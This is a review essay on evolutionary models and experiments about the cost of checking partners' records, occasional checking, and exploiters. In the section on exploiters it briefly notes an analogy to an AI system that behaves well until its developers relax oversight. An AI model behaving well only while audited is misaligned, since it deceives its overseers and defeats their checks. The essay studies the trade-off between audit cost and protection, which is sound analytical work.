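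A customer could also share the records with friends. Nakamura and Dieckmann start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that information can be copied at almost no cost, yet in their model every checker buys its own. If ten villagers shared one subscription, the evader would return. Nakamura and Dieckmann also mention that monitors might sell good reputations to the people they rate, but leave this to further work. Clients who compare only their own earnings would punish a monitor that did this often, but they might not notice a few sales.

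### When the recipient files the report

On many online platforms, only the participants see a transaction, and the platform relies on customers to write reviews. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018) model this case in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*. After each encounter, the recipient can pay k to report what the donor did. If the recipient stays silent, the donor's new reputation is based on a guess that is equally likely to be "helped" or "refused".

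This looks like Suzuki and Kimura's failed version, in which recipients did the recording, except that donors here can tell, with some chance of error, whether a recipient will report. A donor can therefore treat four kinds of recipient differently, depending on whether they are good or bad and whether they are expected to report. Together with a separate choice about whether to report, this makes 32 possible strategies.

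The strategy that does best helps only recipients who are good and expected to report. Helping them earns the donor a good reputation, while an act towards a silent recipient goes unrecorded, so there is no point in paying c for it. People who are known to report are therefore rewarded with help. Nobody has to pay to monitor them, because Santos and colleagues let donors anticipate reports for free.

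They studied 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1, under all 16 assessment rules that depend on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. At a reporting cost of 0.1, with all errors at 1%, stern judging gave the most cooperation and simple standing the second most. Another rule did as well as simple standing, but it is the same rule with the names "good" and "bad" swapped. Image scoring never brought cooperation above 20%. Under stern judging, cooperation survived when reporting cost a fifth as much as helping and donors were wrong about one recipient in ten.

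Under stern judging, the population spends as much time in a state where everyone stays "bad" and helps only "bad" reporters as in one where everyone helps only "good" reporters. Both states are equally cooperative, and the labels are a convention.

Higher reporting costs and poorer anticipation both reduce cooperation, even though the reward for reporting is large. If donors are wrong about a recipient's intentions with probability τ, reporting raises the recipient's chance of getting help by 1 − 2τ. With b = 5 and τ = 0.1, that increase is worth 4 per round, or 20 times a reporting cost of 0.2.

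The weak point is probably the same kind of leniency as in the prepaid village. When everybody reports, donors who would also help silent recipients do as well as donors who wouldn't. Santos and colleagues found that the lenient donors in fact do slightly better, because a strict donor sometimes mistakes a reporter for a silent recipient and refuses to help, and the refusal goes on the donor's record.

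In the preliminary results of Sasaki and colleagues, mistakes about payment had the opposite effect and favoured strict payers. Everyone in their village reads the same list, so when it wrongly shows someone as a non-payer, others can refuse to help that person without blame. In the model of Santos and colleagues, each donor makes its own guess, and nobody excuses a donor who guesses wrong.

Once lenient donors are common, a player who stays silent loses nothing and saves the reporting cost k. The payoff gap between silent and reporting players is then a constant k, as it is between cooperators and checkers, so the same formula gives the probability that a single silent player takes over. With 50 players and the copying rule that Santos and colleagues use, that probability is 18% when k is 0.2 and about 3% when k is 0.02, compared with 2% for a neutral mutant. This would explain why a cost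 that is tiny next to the reward still matters so much.

A bluffer might do even better by appearing likely to report, getting the help, and then staying silent. Players in the model cannot do this deliberately, because donors anticipate whether a recipient will report, apart from random errors. Santos and colleagues name bluffing and false reports as topics for future work. They recommend that real platforms publish each user's past reviews, which would show who habitually stays silent and give users a reputation for reporting. Nakamura and Dieckmann describe a similar idea in a model by economist Robert Gazzale, where sellers can see which buyers leave feedback and try harder for those who do.

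A published history of reports makes bluffing harder, because a bluffer has to file enough reports to look like someone who reports regularly. But it does little to make the reports accurate. A customer who gives every seller five stars without thinking can build as long a history as a careful customer, with less effort.

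## Can a checker survive by checking less often?

A customer who has bought from the same seller for years inspects only some of the parcels. This is sensible as long as the seller stays the same, because the customer can learn something about all future purchases from a few inspections. A Tit for Tat player still pays k to check in every round, however well the partner has behaved.

Han and colleagues designed a strategy that they call trust-based cooperation, referred to here as the "occasional checker". It starts as Tit for Tat and pays k each round to see what the partner did. It also keeps a score, which rises by one when the partner helps and falls by one when the partner refuses. Once the score reaches a threshold, the occasional checker helps by default and checks each round only with probability p. If a check reveals a refusal, it goes back to Tit for Tat and pays k every round for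 the rest of the game.

In the main version, games last 50 rounds on average, the threshold is 3 and p is 0.25. Two occasional checkers then make 3 checks each before they trust each other and about 12 in the remaining 47 rounds. Each makes about 15 checks, compared with 50 for Tit for Tat, so the average cost per round falls from k to about 0.3k.

### Fifty rounds with an exploiter

A player who knows the threshold can exploit it. Han and colleagues therefore add an exploiter, which behaves exactly like an occasional checker until it has won its partner's trust and refuses to cooperate from then on. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight, and k to the cost of auditing that system.

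The table follows one encounter, with b = 2, c = 1 and k = 0.25.

| Rounds | Occasional checker earns | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: both help and check | 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 | 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 |
| Next 4 on average: exploiter refuses, nobody notices | 4 × (−1) = −4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Remaining 43: both refuse, the checker keeps checking | 43 × (−0.25) = −10.75 | 0 |
| Total | −12.5 | 10.25 |
| Average per round | −0.25 | 0.21 |

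The figure of four rounds comes from a short sum. The exploiter's first refusal always succeeds, its second succeeds with probability 0.75, its third with probability 0.75², and so on. With n rounds left after trust, this adds up to

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p,

which is almost exactly 1/p = 4 when n is 47. (The formulas leave out the 0.25 for the check that exposes the exploiter.)

Most of the occasional checker's loss comes after the betrayal. It loses 4 while the exploiter cheats it, then almost 11 more by paying for 43 checks that only confirm the exploiter is still refusing. Tit for Tat also keeps paying to check and averages −0.21 against the exploiter, so the occasional checker does only slightly worse. A strategy that gave up on the partner for good after one bad check would lose 1.75 in total instead of 12.5.

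Whether a newcomer can spread depends on what it earns when nearly everyone else is an occasional checker. The occasional checkers earn 0.93 per round. A lone exploiter earns 0.21 and a lone defector 0.04, so neither can spread. Tit for Tat also earns less, at 0.75. Only an unconditional cooperator earns more than the occasional checkers, at 1.00.

Checking less often therefore reduces the cooperator's advantage from 0.25 per round, which it would have over Tit for Tat, to 0.074, but doesn't remove it. In a village of 100 with selection strength 0.1, a single cooperator replaces the occasional checkers 1.4% of the time and would replace Tit for Tat players 2.7% of the time. A mutant that earns the same as everyone else would take over 1% of the time.

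### Five strategies in three games

Han and colleagues put the occasional checker and the exploiter into a population of 100 with Tit for Tat, unconditional cooperators and defectors. They use the Fermi rule with selection strength 0.1 and rare mutation, and their results are again shares of time.

When checking is free, the population consists of Tit for Tat players or occasional checkers most of the time. As the cost of checking, k, rises from zero, Tit for Tat declines sharply and occasional checkers take its place. Occasional checkers are the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3, and defectors are the most common at high costs. Adding the two new strategies raises cooperation at every cost that Han and colleagues tried, even when a check costs about as much as helping. The same patterns appear with trust thresholds of 5 and 10.

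They also varied the stakes by multiplying b and c while leaving k at 0.25. In games of 20 rounds, defectors win when the stakes are a tenth as large, because checking costs too much relative to what it protects. Occasional checkers do best at medium stakes. When the stakes are a thousand times larger, exploiters dominate the population nearly all the time. One reason is that exploiters help one another for three rounds, which is enough for them to earn more than a defector among them. In longer games, occasional checkers remain the most common strategy even at high stakes.

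Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to other games. In all of them each player earns 1 if both help and nothing if both refuse, but the games differ in what happens when only one helps. Perret and colleagues give these examples:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the one who refuses gets 2 and the one who helps loses 1. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.
- In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Someone who shovels alone still gains 0.25, and the one who sits in the car gets 1.25.
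- In the Stag Hunt, it takes two to catch a stag. Someone who hunts alone loses 1, and the one who stayed away gets only 0.1.

They found that occasional checkers are common in all three. The next table gives new calculations from their payoff formulas at k = 0.25, with the other settings as above. The shares of time are rounded.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
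| Occasional checkers | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Tit for Tat | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 5% | 29% | 49% |
| Exploiters | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Defectors | 27% | 14% | 7% |
| Rounds in which players help | 58% | 77% | 89% |
| The same without occasional checkers and exploiters | 33% | 68% | 85% |

Trust increases cooperation most where the temptation to refuse is greatest. Perret and colleagues conclude that it does not increase cooperation in the Stag Hunt, and the gain there is small.

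The Snowdrift results are the least certain in the table because cooperators and defectors can coexist in that game, at half each with these payoffs, which makes the rare-mutation method less reliable. Selection is weak enough here for chance to break up such a mixture fairly soon. With stronger selection or more frequent mutation, the population would spend much of its time in mixtures that the table leaves out.

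### Why unconditional cooperators thrive in two of the games

Unconditional cooperators invade equally easily in every game. Among occasional checkers or Tit for Tat players, everyone always helps, so the payoffs for one-sided help don't matter. A cooperator's only advantage is the saving on checks, and its chance of taking over a village of occasional checkers is 1.4% in each game.

How long cooperators last depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector among cooperators earns 2 while they earn 1, and it takes over the village 9.7% of the time. In the Snowdrift game, it earns 1.25 and takes over 1.6% of the time. In the Stag Hunt, it earns 0.1, less than the cooperators do, and takes over 0.2% of the time. Across all four possible types of mutant, a village of unconditional cooperators lasts through about 20 mutants before one takes over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, about 100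 in the Snowdrift game and about 290 in the Stag Hunt.

Perret and colleagues therefore describe reciprocity in the Stag Hunt as a springboard. Defectors resist a lone cooperator because hunting alone loses 1, so players who check are needed to break up a village of defectors. Cooperators can then replace the checkers, whose protection they no longer need. Perret and colleagues point out that lowering the cost of checks would therefore raise cooperation much less in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

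### How few checks are enough?

An unconditional cooperator's advantage is proportional to the number of checks, so the occasional checker should check as rarely as possible. Perret and colleagues tried p = 0.04, or one check in 25 rounds. Cooperation increased in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

At p = 0.04, an exploiter gets away with refusing to help for about 21 rounds instead of 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this earns it a payoff of about 43 over the 47 rounds after trust is established, nearly as much as the residents earn by helping each other. It earns about 27 in the Snowdrift game and about 2 in the Stag Hunt, so in those two games exploiting a partner who rarely checks is still a bad strategy, and the population saves on checks.

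The exploiter's average in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.90 per round, still slightly below the residents' 0.98. But exploiters now need to make up only 12% of the village to earn more than occasional checkers, compared with 71% when p is 0.25. Using the same method as the table above, exploiters become the most common strategy, at 31% of the time, and players help in 43% of rounds instead of 58%.

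Han and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied p in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Except when checking is free, occasional checkers are most frequent at an intermediate p. If they check too rarely, Tit for Tat wins when the checking cost is low, exploiters win when it is medium, and defectors win when it is high. Adding the two trust-based strategies can reduce cooperation if both the checking cost and p are low, because Tit for Tat alone would have kept the exploiters out.

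The lowest safe p depends on the length of the game. A lone exploiter does worse than the residents if

b[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p < n(b − c − pk).

With b = 2, c = 1, k = 0.25 and n = 47, this requires p to be above about 3.5%, or an average of 1.6 checks per partner after trust is won. The number of checks needed hardly changes with the length of the game. If 470 rounds remain, p can fall to about 0.34%, which is still 1.6 checks. With b = 3 and c = 1, fewer than one check is enough on average.

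So occasional checking turns a per-round cost into a nearly fixed cost per partner, here a little under five checks. Tit for Tat needed a cost of that kind, as well as long games, to hold a large population.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

Perret and colleagues also let players do the opposite of what they intend with some probability. More mistakes mean fewer occasional checkers and more defectors in all three games, but occasional checkers are still common when 5% of acts go wrong. They raise cooperation most in the Prisoner's Dilemma at an error rate of 2% to 3%. In the Stag Hunt, trust made little difference without mistakes, but it raises cooperation as soon as there are any. The results hold for error rates up to 10% and for games of 100 rounds.

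Checking less often helps because unnoticed mistakes don't trigger retaliation. When players make mistakes 5% of the time, two Tit for Tat players reach their first one after about 10 rounds on average, and a run of retaliation follows. They have less than a 1% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a mistake. Two occasional checkers who already trust each other overlook three mistakes out of four, so they have a 31% chance of getting through the remaining 47 rounds without either catching the other in one. If p is 0.04, that chance rises to 83%.

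Mistakes also make a bad check harder to interpret. An honest partner's slip looks the same as an exploiter's first refusal, and after either one the strategy withdraws its trust for the rest of the game.

### What if people could choose how often to check?

Both papers fix the threshold and p. Perret and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose letting both values evolve. Their payoffs suggest the results would not be encouraging.

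In a village of occasional checkers with no exploiters, anyone who checks a little less earns a little more. Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.20 saves about 0.012 per round. Suppose now that a share s of partners are exploiters. Each round before discovery costs the checker c but saves k, because after discovery it pays for a check every round. The losses that depend on p are then approximately

s(c − k)/p + (1 − s)kpn,

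where the term on the left is the price of finding exploiters late and the term on the right is the price of checking honest partners. With the same numbers as before, checking a quarter of the time is the best policy only if about half of all partners are exploiters. If 5% are, the best p is about 5%. If fewer than about 1.4% are, the best policy is to stop checking altogether once trust is won.

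If villagers copy whoever does best, p should drift down while exploiters are rare, until it falls below 3.5% and exploiters can invade. Tit for Tat had the same problem with defectors. Nobody seems to have simulated whether p would recover before exploiters took over.

The other restriction is that the occasional checker never trusts again after a betrayal. Perret and colleagues note that people rebuild trust in real life, which could make long-term cooperation more common but might also help exploiters. A rough calculation supports this concern. Suppose that an exploiter can regain trust by helping once while the partner still refuses and then cooperating for three more rounds. It would lose 1.25 in the first round, earn 2.25 over the next three and gain 8 from about four rounds of renewed cheating. Its total would be 9 over 8 rounds, or 1.13 per round, which is more than the 0.93 that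 honest occasional checkers earn. At this rate of checking, the probation would have to last about 13 rounds before repeated betrayal earned no more than honest checking.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect. The exploiter and its partner have the same threshold, so the exploiter knows exactly when the partner begins to trust it. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for the occasional checker. A real exploiter would have to guess the threshold or spend effort finding it out, and people have good reason to keep it secret.

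### A public record with gaps

When partners change every round, the closest equivalent of checking less often is recording fewer acts. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, study a public record that captures each donor's act only with probability q. Otherwise, the donor keeps its previous reputation. They find that q affects neither which social norms are evolutionarily stable nor how much people cooperate.

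An example with b = 3, c = 1 and either simple standing or stern judging shows why. If the village records every act, a good reputation lasts until its owner next acts as a donor. The owner receives help once on average in that time, so the reputation is worth 3. If the village records one act in ten, a good reputation lasts ten times as long and is worth 30, but helping a good person is only a tenth as likely to affect it. The expected reward for helping is still 0.1 × 30 = 3, which exceeds the cost of 1.

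Kim and Murase prove the general result from the stability conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues, who calculate the long-term value of being good rather than bad, Δv. In each situation, helping is the best response if

[R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv > c,

where R is the chance that the assessment rule gives the donor a good name after that act. Recording only a fraction q of acts multiplies the difference in brackets by q and multiplies Δv by 1/q. The share of people in good standing also stays the same, because missing entries slow down the loss and the recovery of good names equally. The proof covers assessment rules that consider the donor's own reputation as well.

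Cooperation can survive when most acts go unrecorded, but donors must still be able to look up reputations often enough. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation requires the chance of knowing a stranger's score to exceed c/b. Kim and Murase reach the same condition for what they call "reputation fading", where a donor can't find out the recipient's reputation. People must help strangers whose reputation is unknown, and they must be able to look up reputations in more than c/b of their encounters, or a third when b = 3 and c = 1.

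Donors can check reputations less often if they fine people with bad reputations instead of only refusing to help them, because those people then lose the fine as well as the help. With a fine that takes 1.5 from the target and 0.5 from the donor, checking 22% of recipients is enough.

### Could a village keep its records for less?

A village that pays for its records jointly could save a lot by recording only some acts. If witnessing and writing down an act costs 0.05, recording every act costs each villager an average of 0.05 per round. Recording one act in ten cuts that to 0.005 without reducing cooperation. The prepaid account and the tax-funded institution described earlier would then both need a much smaller fee.

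There is a limit to how few acts witnesses can record. Kim and Murase assume that people stay in the village much longer than it takes for reputations to change. Someone who expects to leave before anyone records another act has no reason to earn back a good name. In the running example, where a player takes part in ten rounds on average, a defector does worse than others only if witnesses record more than 5.6% of acts. If the average is 1,000 rounds, 0.05% is enough. Both thresholds amount to about half a recorded act per villager per lifetime, so, as with occasional checking, the number of observations per person matters more than the rate.

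Sparse records also concentrate the effects of bad luck on fewer people. When a donor's help fails by mistake and a witness records it, the donor keeps a bad reputation for about ten acts instead of one. Such entries are ten times rarer, so the average villager is no worse off, but the villagers who receive one suffer more.

The saving also requires all villagers to use the same record of reputations. If they form private opinions, they agree less when they observe less. Kim and Murase note that if only one person sees each act, the village may end up with the independent opinions that Murase and Hilbe studied. A village of checkers can't last under those conditions.

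None of this explains why any individual would pay to observe. In Kim and Murase's model observation is free, and q is a fixed feature of the village that no mutant can change. If each observation has a cost, evaders again do better than witnesses. A witness who records one act in ten earns only 0.005 less per round than an evader, compared with 0.05 less for a witness who records everything. But such witnesses must make up more than 56% of the village, instead of 5.6%, to keep defectors out. Starting from 1% evaders, they fall below that level after about 870 units of time, compared with 150 when they record everything. Recording less therefore delays the point at which defection becomes profitable by a factor of about six.

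With a fixed partner, one check that exposes a cheat protects the checker for the rest of the game, so a few checks can work as well as many. But when partners change every round, what a villager learns about one partner doesn't help it in the next round. Under simple standing, a villager who looks up half of the recipients bears half the checking cost of a full-time checker and avoids half as much wasted help, so its payoff lies exactly halfway between the full-time checker's and the unconditional cooperator's. If always checking earns no more than unconditional cooperation, neither does checking occasionally.

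## Do people pay to check, and do they copy what pays?

The models assume that some people will pay k to learn a partner's record, and that people copy whoever earns more. Experimenters have tested these assumptions in separate studies, with players, mostly students, who earned real money.

### What could players buy?

Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, put 120 students into anonymous groups of four. In each round, a computer paired them at random and made one of each pair the seller, who could keep a good or give it to the buyer. Giving cost the seller 6 points and earned the buyer 12. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.93. In one version, sellers could pay 1 point to see what the buyer had done as a seller in the last six rounds. In another, buyers could pay 1 point to report the seller's act, and later sellers could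 read the reports for free. A third version had no records.

*Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which players chose their own partners. The 120 students played a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 20 and c = 10 for 15 rounds. Each student started with four neighbours and could ask for a new one or drop an old one in every round. Before accepting someone new, a player could look up what that person had chosen in the current round, at a price of 0, 4 or 8.

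In Goeschl and Jarke (2014), *Trust, but verify?*, 152 students played 12 rounds of a trust game, each with the same partner throughout. A truster got 15 tokens for declining to trust, or, if they trusted, 30 when the trustee honoured the trust and 5 when the trustee did not. Some trusters learned the outcome automatically, others could check it for free, and the rest had to pay 5 tokens per check. Trustees never found out whether the truster had checked.

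In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 people played 100 rounds with changing partners. Helping cost 200 points and earned the recipient 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions for free. Some could also find out, for free or for 5 points, what the recipient had known about the other person when making one of those decisions. That information shows whether a refusal was justified.

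The table divides each price by what a player loses by helping someone who gives nothing back, so that c = 1 as before. (In the trust game, that loss is the 10 tokens a truster loses when cheated.)

| Experiment | What the money bought | k | How often players paid | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and Casari | A stranger's recent record | 0.17 | 12% of the time | 49% (48% with no records) |
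| Camera and Casari | A report on a stranger | 0.17 | 24.5% of the time | 38% (48% with no records) |
| Antonioni and colleagues | A possible partner's current choice | 0.4 | Under 80% of cooperators (95% when free) | 57% (75% when free) |
| Antonioni and colleagues | The same | 0.8 | About 60% of cooperators | 38% |
| Goeschl and Jarke | A regular partner's last act | 0.5 | 47% of acts of trust (100% when free) | Trust in 71% of rounds (69% when free) |
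| Swakman and colleagues | The context of a past decision | 0.025 | About 11% of decisions (54% when free) | 51% (60% when free) |

The request rates in the last row are estimates from the number of requests in the paper's regressions.

### Does checking fall as its price rises?

Checking fell in all three experiments that offered the same information both free and at a price. The drop was largest where the price was lowest, in Swakman and colleagues' experiment, where donors made about four fifths fewer requests once a request cost a fortieth as much as helping. They could do without the extra information because they had already learned most of what they wanted to know from the three decisions they saw for free. Donors asked most often when those decisions were mixed, which suggests that they used the extra information to break ties.

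The price matters less to people who have more at stake. In the networks of Antonioni and colleagues, defectors almost stopped looking as soon as it cost anything. They lose nothing by meeting another defector and gain from meeting a cooperator, so they have no use for the information, as the models assume. Cooperators went on paying, and at the higher price they probably paid too much. A cooperator who accepts a defector unseen loses 10 in that round and can cut the link in the next, so a look saves about 10 times the share of defectors among possible partners. At a price of 8, that share has to be about four fifths. Towards the end of those sessions, about three fifths of the players were defecting, yet some 60% of cooperators still looked. (Players could cut only one link per round, so a look was worth somewhat more to someone with several bad neighbours.)

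Camera and Casari's sellers may have made the opposite mistake, by looking too rarely. A seller who would otherwise help recovers the price of 1 if one look in six leads to a refusal. About half of all sellers refused, so bad records were common, but sellers looked only 12% of the time. Those who had already decided to refuse had no reason to look. The others may have worried about refusing, because it went on their own record and could set off more refusals in such a small group.

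The buyers who paid to report are harder to explain. Suzuki and Kimura proved that recording never benefits the person recording, but their proof assumes a very large population. In a group of four, a buyer who reports a refusal will later be the seller to the same person about 0.8 times, on average, while the report is still on the record. If the report leads the buyer to refuse at those meetings, it saves up to 4.7 points and costs 1. So even selfish players had a reason to report refusals, yet buyers reported only 16% of refusals and 33% of the acts of help they received. They seem to have been paying to reward people who had helped them, a motive that the models leave out.

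### Do people check less as they get to know a partner?

Only Goeschl and Jarke kept the same pairs together while charging for each look, so theirs is the best test of the occasional checker. Most trusters paid to look in the first round. After the fifth round, trusting without looking was more common than trusting and looking. Individual trusters looked less often only if they had already seen the trustee behave well.

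The average truster trusted in about 8.5 of the 12 rounds and paid to check about four times. An occasional checker with the settings of Han and colleagues (three certain checks, then a one in four chance of checking in each later round) would check about 4.4 times in 8.5 rounds. The match is close even though nobody chose those settings to fit this experiment, but individuals differed widely. Some people's stated beliefs could not explain their checking. Trusters who disliked risk or betrayal more were less likely to trust without checking.

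Some trustees also acted like the exploiter, which behaves well until its partner stops checking. Trustees guessed correctly that trusters would look less over time. When looking cost money, trusters' share of the pair's joint earnings fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six. When they learned the outcome automatically, their share fell only from 50% to 45%. On average, trustees who cheated in a round estimated a 47% chance that the truster was looking, compared with 68% among those who behaved well.

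Part of this late cheating happened because everyone knew the game would end after round 12, not because of checking. Trust collapsed in the last two rounds even when trusters saw everything. In the models another round may always follow, so there is no known last round to exploit.

### Did paid information raise cooperation?

Players who could buy information did not cooperate significantly more than players who had none or got it free in any of the four experiments. Camera and Casari provide the most direct test, because one of their versions offered no information. Sellers helped 49% of the time when they could look up records and 48% of the time without them. When buyers could pay for reports, cooperation fell to 38%, and it was only 25% in the last of each student's five games.

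Groups also earned less with records than without them. Of a possible 12 points per round from cooperation, they gained 5.8 without records, 5.7 with paid viewing and 4.0 with paid reporting. The fees explain little of the difference, at 0.24 points per round for viewing and 0.49 for reporting. With paid viewing, the players who helped most often did somewhat better than similar players without records, and frequent defectors did somewhat worse, but the shift was too small to make defection unattractive.

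In Camera and Casari's regression, sellers who saw that a buyer had mostly helped were about 41 percentage points more likely to help, while seeing a mostly bad record made no significant difference. But too few sellers looked at records for this to change what a typical player could expect. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, cooperation lasts only if players know the record more than c/b of the time, which is half the time in this game.

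In the changing networks, charging for information that had been free reduced cooperation from 75% to 57% at the lower price and 38% at the higher one. Antonioni and colleagues think that cooperators who didn't check let defectors in unnoticed, which made cooperation less worthwhile for everyone. At the lower price, some groups became mostly cooperators and others mostly defectors. The models produce the same kind of split when two outcomes are stable and the starting mixture determines which one occurs, but with only four runs at each price, the split in the experiment may be due to chance.

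Trust between regular partners held up much better. The journal version of the paper (Goeschl and Jarke 2017) also tested a low price for looking, a high price, and no option to look. Trust and joint earnings did not differ significantly between these conditions, and pairs realised almost half of the possible gains even when trusters could not look. Trusters' beliefs about how trustees would behave hardly changed either. The models don't allow for this, because their defectors cheat whenever nobody is watching. Many real trustees apparently don't, which lowers both the value of checking and the damage from not checking.

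### Which record do people want?

The highest price at which checking can be stable is lower under simple standing than under stern judging, so it matters which rule people follow. In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, 62.5% of the free requests for information and 87.5% of the paid ones were about refusals. Donors tended to help people who had refused a selfish person and to turn away people who had refused a helpful one, as simple standing requires. Information about an act of help had a weaker effect. All but one of the individuals who used the extra information consistently responded to the reasons for refusals. The exception responded to whom the recipient had helped, as a stern judge would.

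This is evidence for the rule with the lower ceiling. However, the most common type of player used only the free information and responded to how often the recipient had helped, as an image scorer does. These players helped 81% of recipients shown to have helped three times and 4% of those shown to have refused three times. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors were rare.

People in the same village may therefore judge by different rules, a possibility that most of the models exclude. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, derive a theory in which several strategies coexist in every cooperative equilibrium, and report that more than 75% of participants in their experiment played strategies from the predicted set. This result is stronger evidence for the theory if the set contains few strategies.

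### Do people copy those who earn more?

The replicator equation assumes that people are more likely to copy someone else's strategy when the gap in earnings is larger. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) measured how 400 students, in groups of 16, changed strategies. Each student played a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds, choosing one action for all four, and saw what the neighbours did and earned. The payoffs were those of the running example, b = 3 and c = 1 in units of ten cents, with ten cents added to each payoff.

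At the start of the game, 62% of choices matched the action of the best-earning player in the neighbourhood, counting the chooser. The further ahead the best-earning neighbour who had chosen the other action was, the more likely a player was to switch to it. Fitting the Fermi rule to these switches gave a selection strength of 1.20 ± 0.25. If this is a value per euro, like the payoffs, then β is about 0.5 on the scale used for the village, because one unit of payoff per partner is 40 cents per round here. That is between 0.1, the value used for most of the village calculations, and 1.

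At β = 0.5, people respond clearly to the large earnings gaps between defectors and cooperators but hardly at all to the cost of a cheap check. If a check costs k = 0.05, a checker who compared earnings with an unconditional cooperator would copy the cooperator 50.6% of the time.

The 62% figure exaggerates how much people copy, because with only two actions, a player who chooses for some other reason will often match the best neighbour by accident. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the choices of the same 400 players and found that about 75% of choices over the whole game looked like copying the best neighbour. But defection was almost always the best-paid action in the neighbourhood, so nearly anyone who defected appeared to be copying. Replacing the players' real neighbours with random ones in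 the analysis lowered the figure only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a similar problem in another experiment. Copying could account for more than 70% of choices, but simulated players who always copied their best neighbour ended up with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never the level that people reached.

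A better test is to hide the earnings from some players. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 people, again in groups of 16 with four neighbours each, for 50 rounds with b = 5 and c = 1. Eighty of them saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions. The regression coefficients imply the following chances of switching:

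| Neighbour's lead over the player | Earnings shown | Earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points behind | 18% | 24% |
| Level | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points ahead | 44% | 35% |

The gap had more than twice the effect when people could see the earnings. Some effect remained when earnings were hidden, probably because people could roughly estimate how a neighbour was doing, or because they changed their behaviour when they did badly themselves. The slope with earnings shown corresponds to a β of about 0.26 on the village's scale, close to the estimate from the older experiment.

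People do copy success, but weakly. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly between the groups, falling in both from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds. Round by round, though, people who saw earnings were somewhat less likely to cooperate, as the models predict when defectors earn more. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that a large gap in earnings may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. They also note that an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no sign of copying, though every player in it received some information about earnings.

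Two other explanations compete with copying. Grujić and colleagues found that players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while those who had just defected became less likely to cooperate. These players were responding to what their partners did, which is closer to Tit for Tat than to copying whoever earns most. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever has worked for them, was the only simulated form of learning that reproduced all the experimental results. Such people would find out how much checking lowers their earnings only by skipping it themselves, so a habit of checking might last longer than imitation predicts.

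### How often do people switch at random?

Models for small populations usually assume that people rarely try a new strategy for no reason. Traulsen and colleagues found that when all four neighbours had made the same choice as a player, leaving nobody different to copy, cooperators still switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Choices that copying couldn't explain made up 38% of the total at the start, and that share fell by about 4% per round, which leaves roughly 15% by round 25.

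These rates are far above the threshold between uniform and mixed populations that Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert calculated in 2006. For two strategies in a group of 16, the threshold is about one random switch per player every 18 rounds. Perret and colleagues defend treating a village as jumping from one uniform state to another, partly because models with random copying account for findings from human experiments. Random copying has support, but people who switch strategies at random this often would seldom form a uniform village.

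Frequent experimenting would help checkers in one way, by always giving them defectors to catch. If a quarter of the villagers picked one of the three strategies at random in each round, a twelfth of the village would be new defectors at any moment. This is more than the 5.6% that makes a check at k = 0.05 worthwhile against a fixed partner. Toupo and colleagues suggest that experimentation may help explain why human societies cooperate, although in their model defectors win when both experimentation and the checking cost are too high.

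However, the measured rates may not be rates of random change. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators can earn the highest possible payoff by defecting, and may do so on purpose. Traulsen and colleagues point this out. The 28% also comes from only 45 such situations. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on their experiment, reports simulations in which random switching raised average earnings over the experiment's 25 rounds. Players may therefore have experimented because it increased their earnings, and might experiment less where it does not. The comment recommends that experiments run for at least 60 rounds.

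### What did the experiments leave out?

Longer sessions would still be too short to show imitation removing checkers. In a village without defectors, with β = 0.5 and k = 0.05, each person would have to make about 55 comparisons with others to halve the ratio of checkers to unconditional cooperators. Players in the copying experiments made at most 50 choices, and their random switching would have hidden such a slow change.

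The experiments also never reached the stage that matters most in the models, when almost everyone cooperates and checking catches nobody. Refusals were common in every game with changing partners. The pairs in the trust game came closest, and people there did stop checking good partners, but because of what they had learned about that one person. No one in the four checking experiments could see that players who skipped the check were earning more, and no one in the copying experiments could buy a check. People may well copy a neighbour who saves money by not checking, but these experiments did not test that.

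The experimenters also had to infer players' strategies from their choices. Swakman and colleagues could classify 131 of their 160 players, and they tested a person's use of the extra information only if that person had requested it at least five times. Someone who checks rarely but always acts on the result would be hard to distinguish from someone who never checks.

The experiments charged small sums of money for checking. For example, a request cost under two euro cents in Swakman and colleagues' experiment, and the more expensive look cost 0.27 Swiss francs in Antonioni and colleagues' networks. In the models, k determines how many people later hold a strategy. In the experiments, a student who spent too much on checks took home a little less, but this did not affect the number of checkers in the next session.
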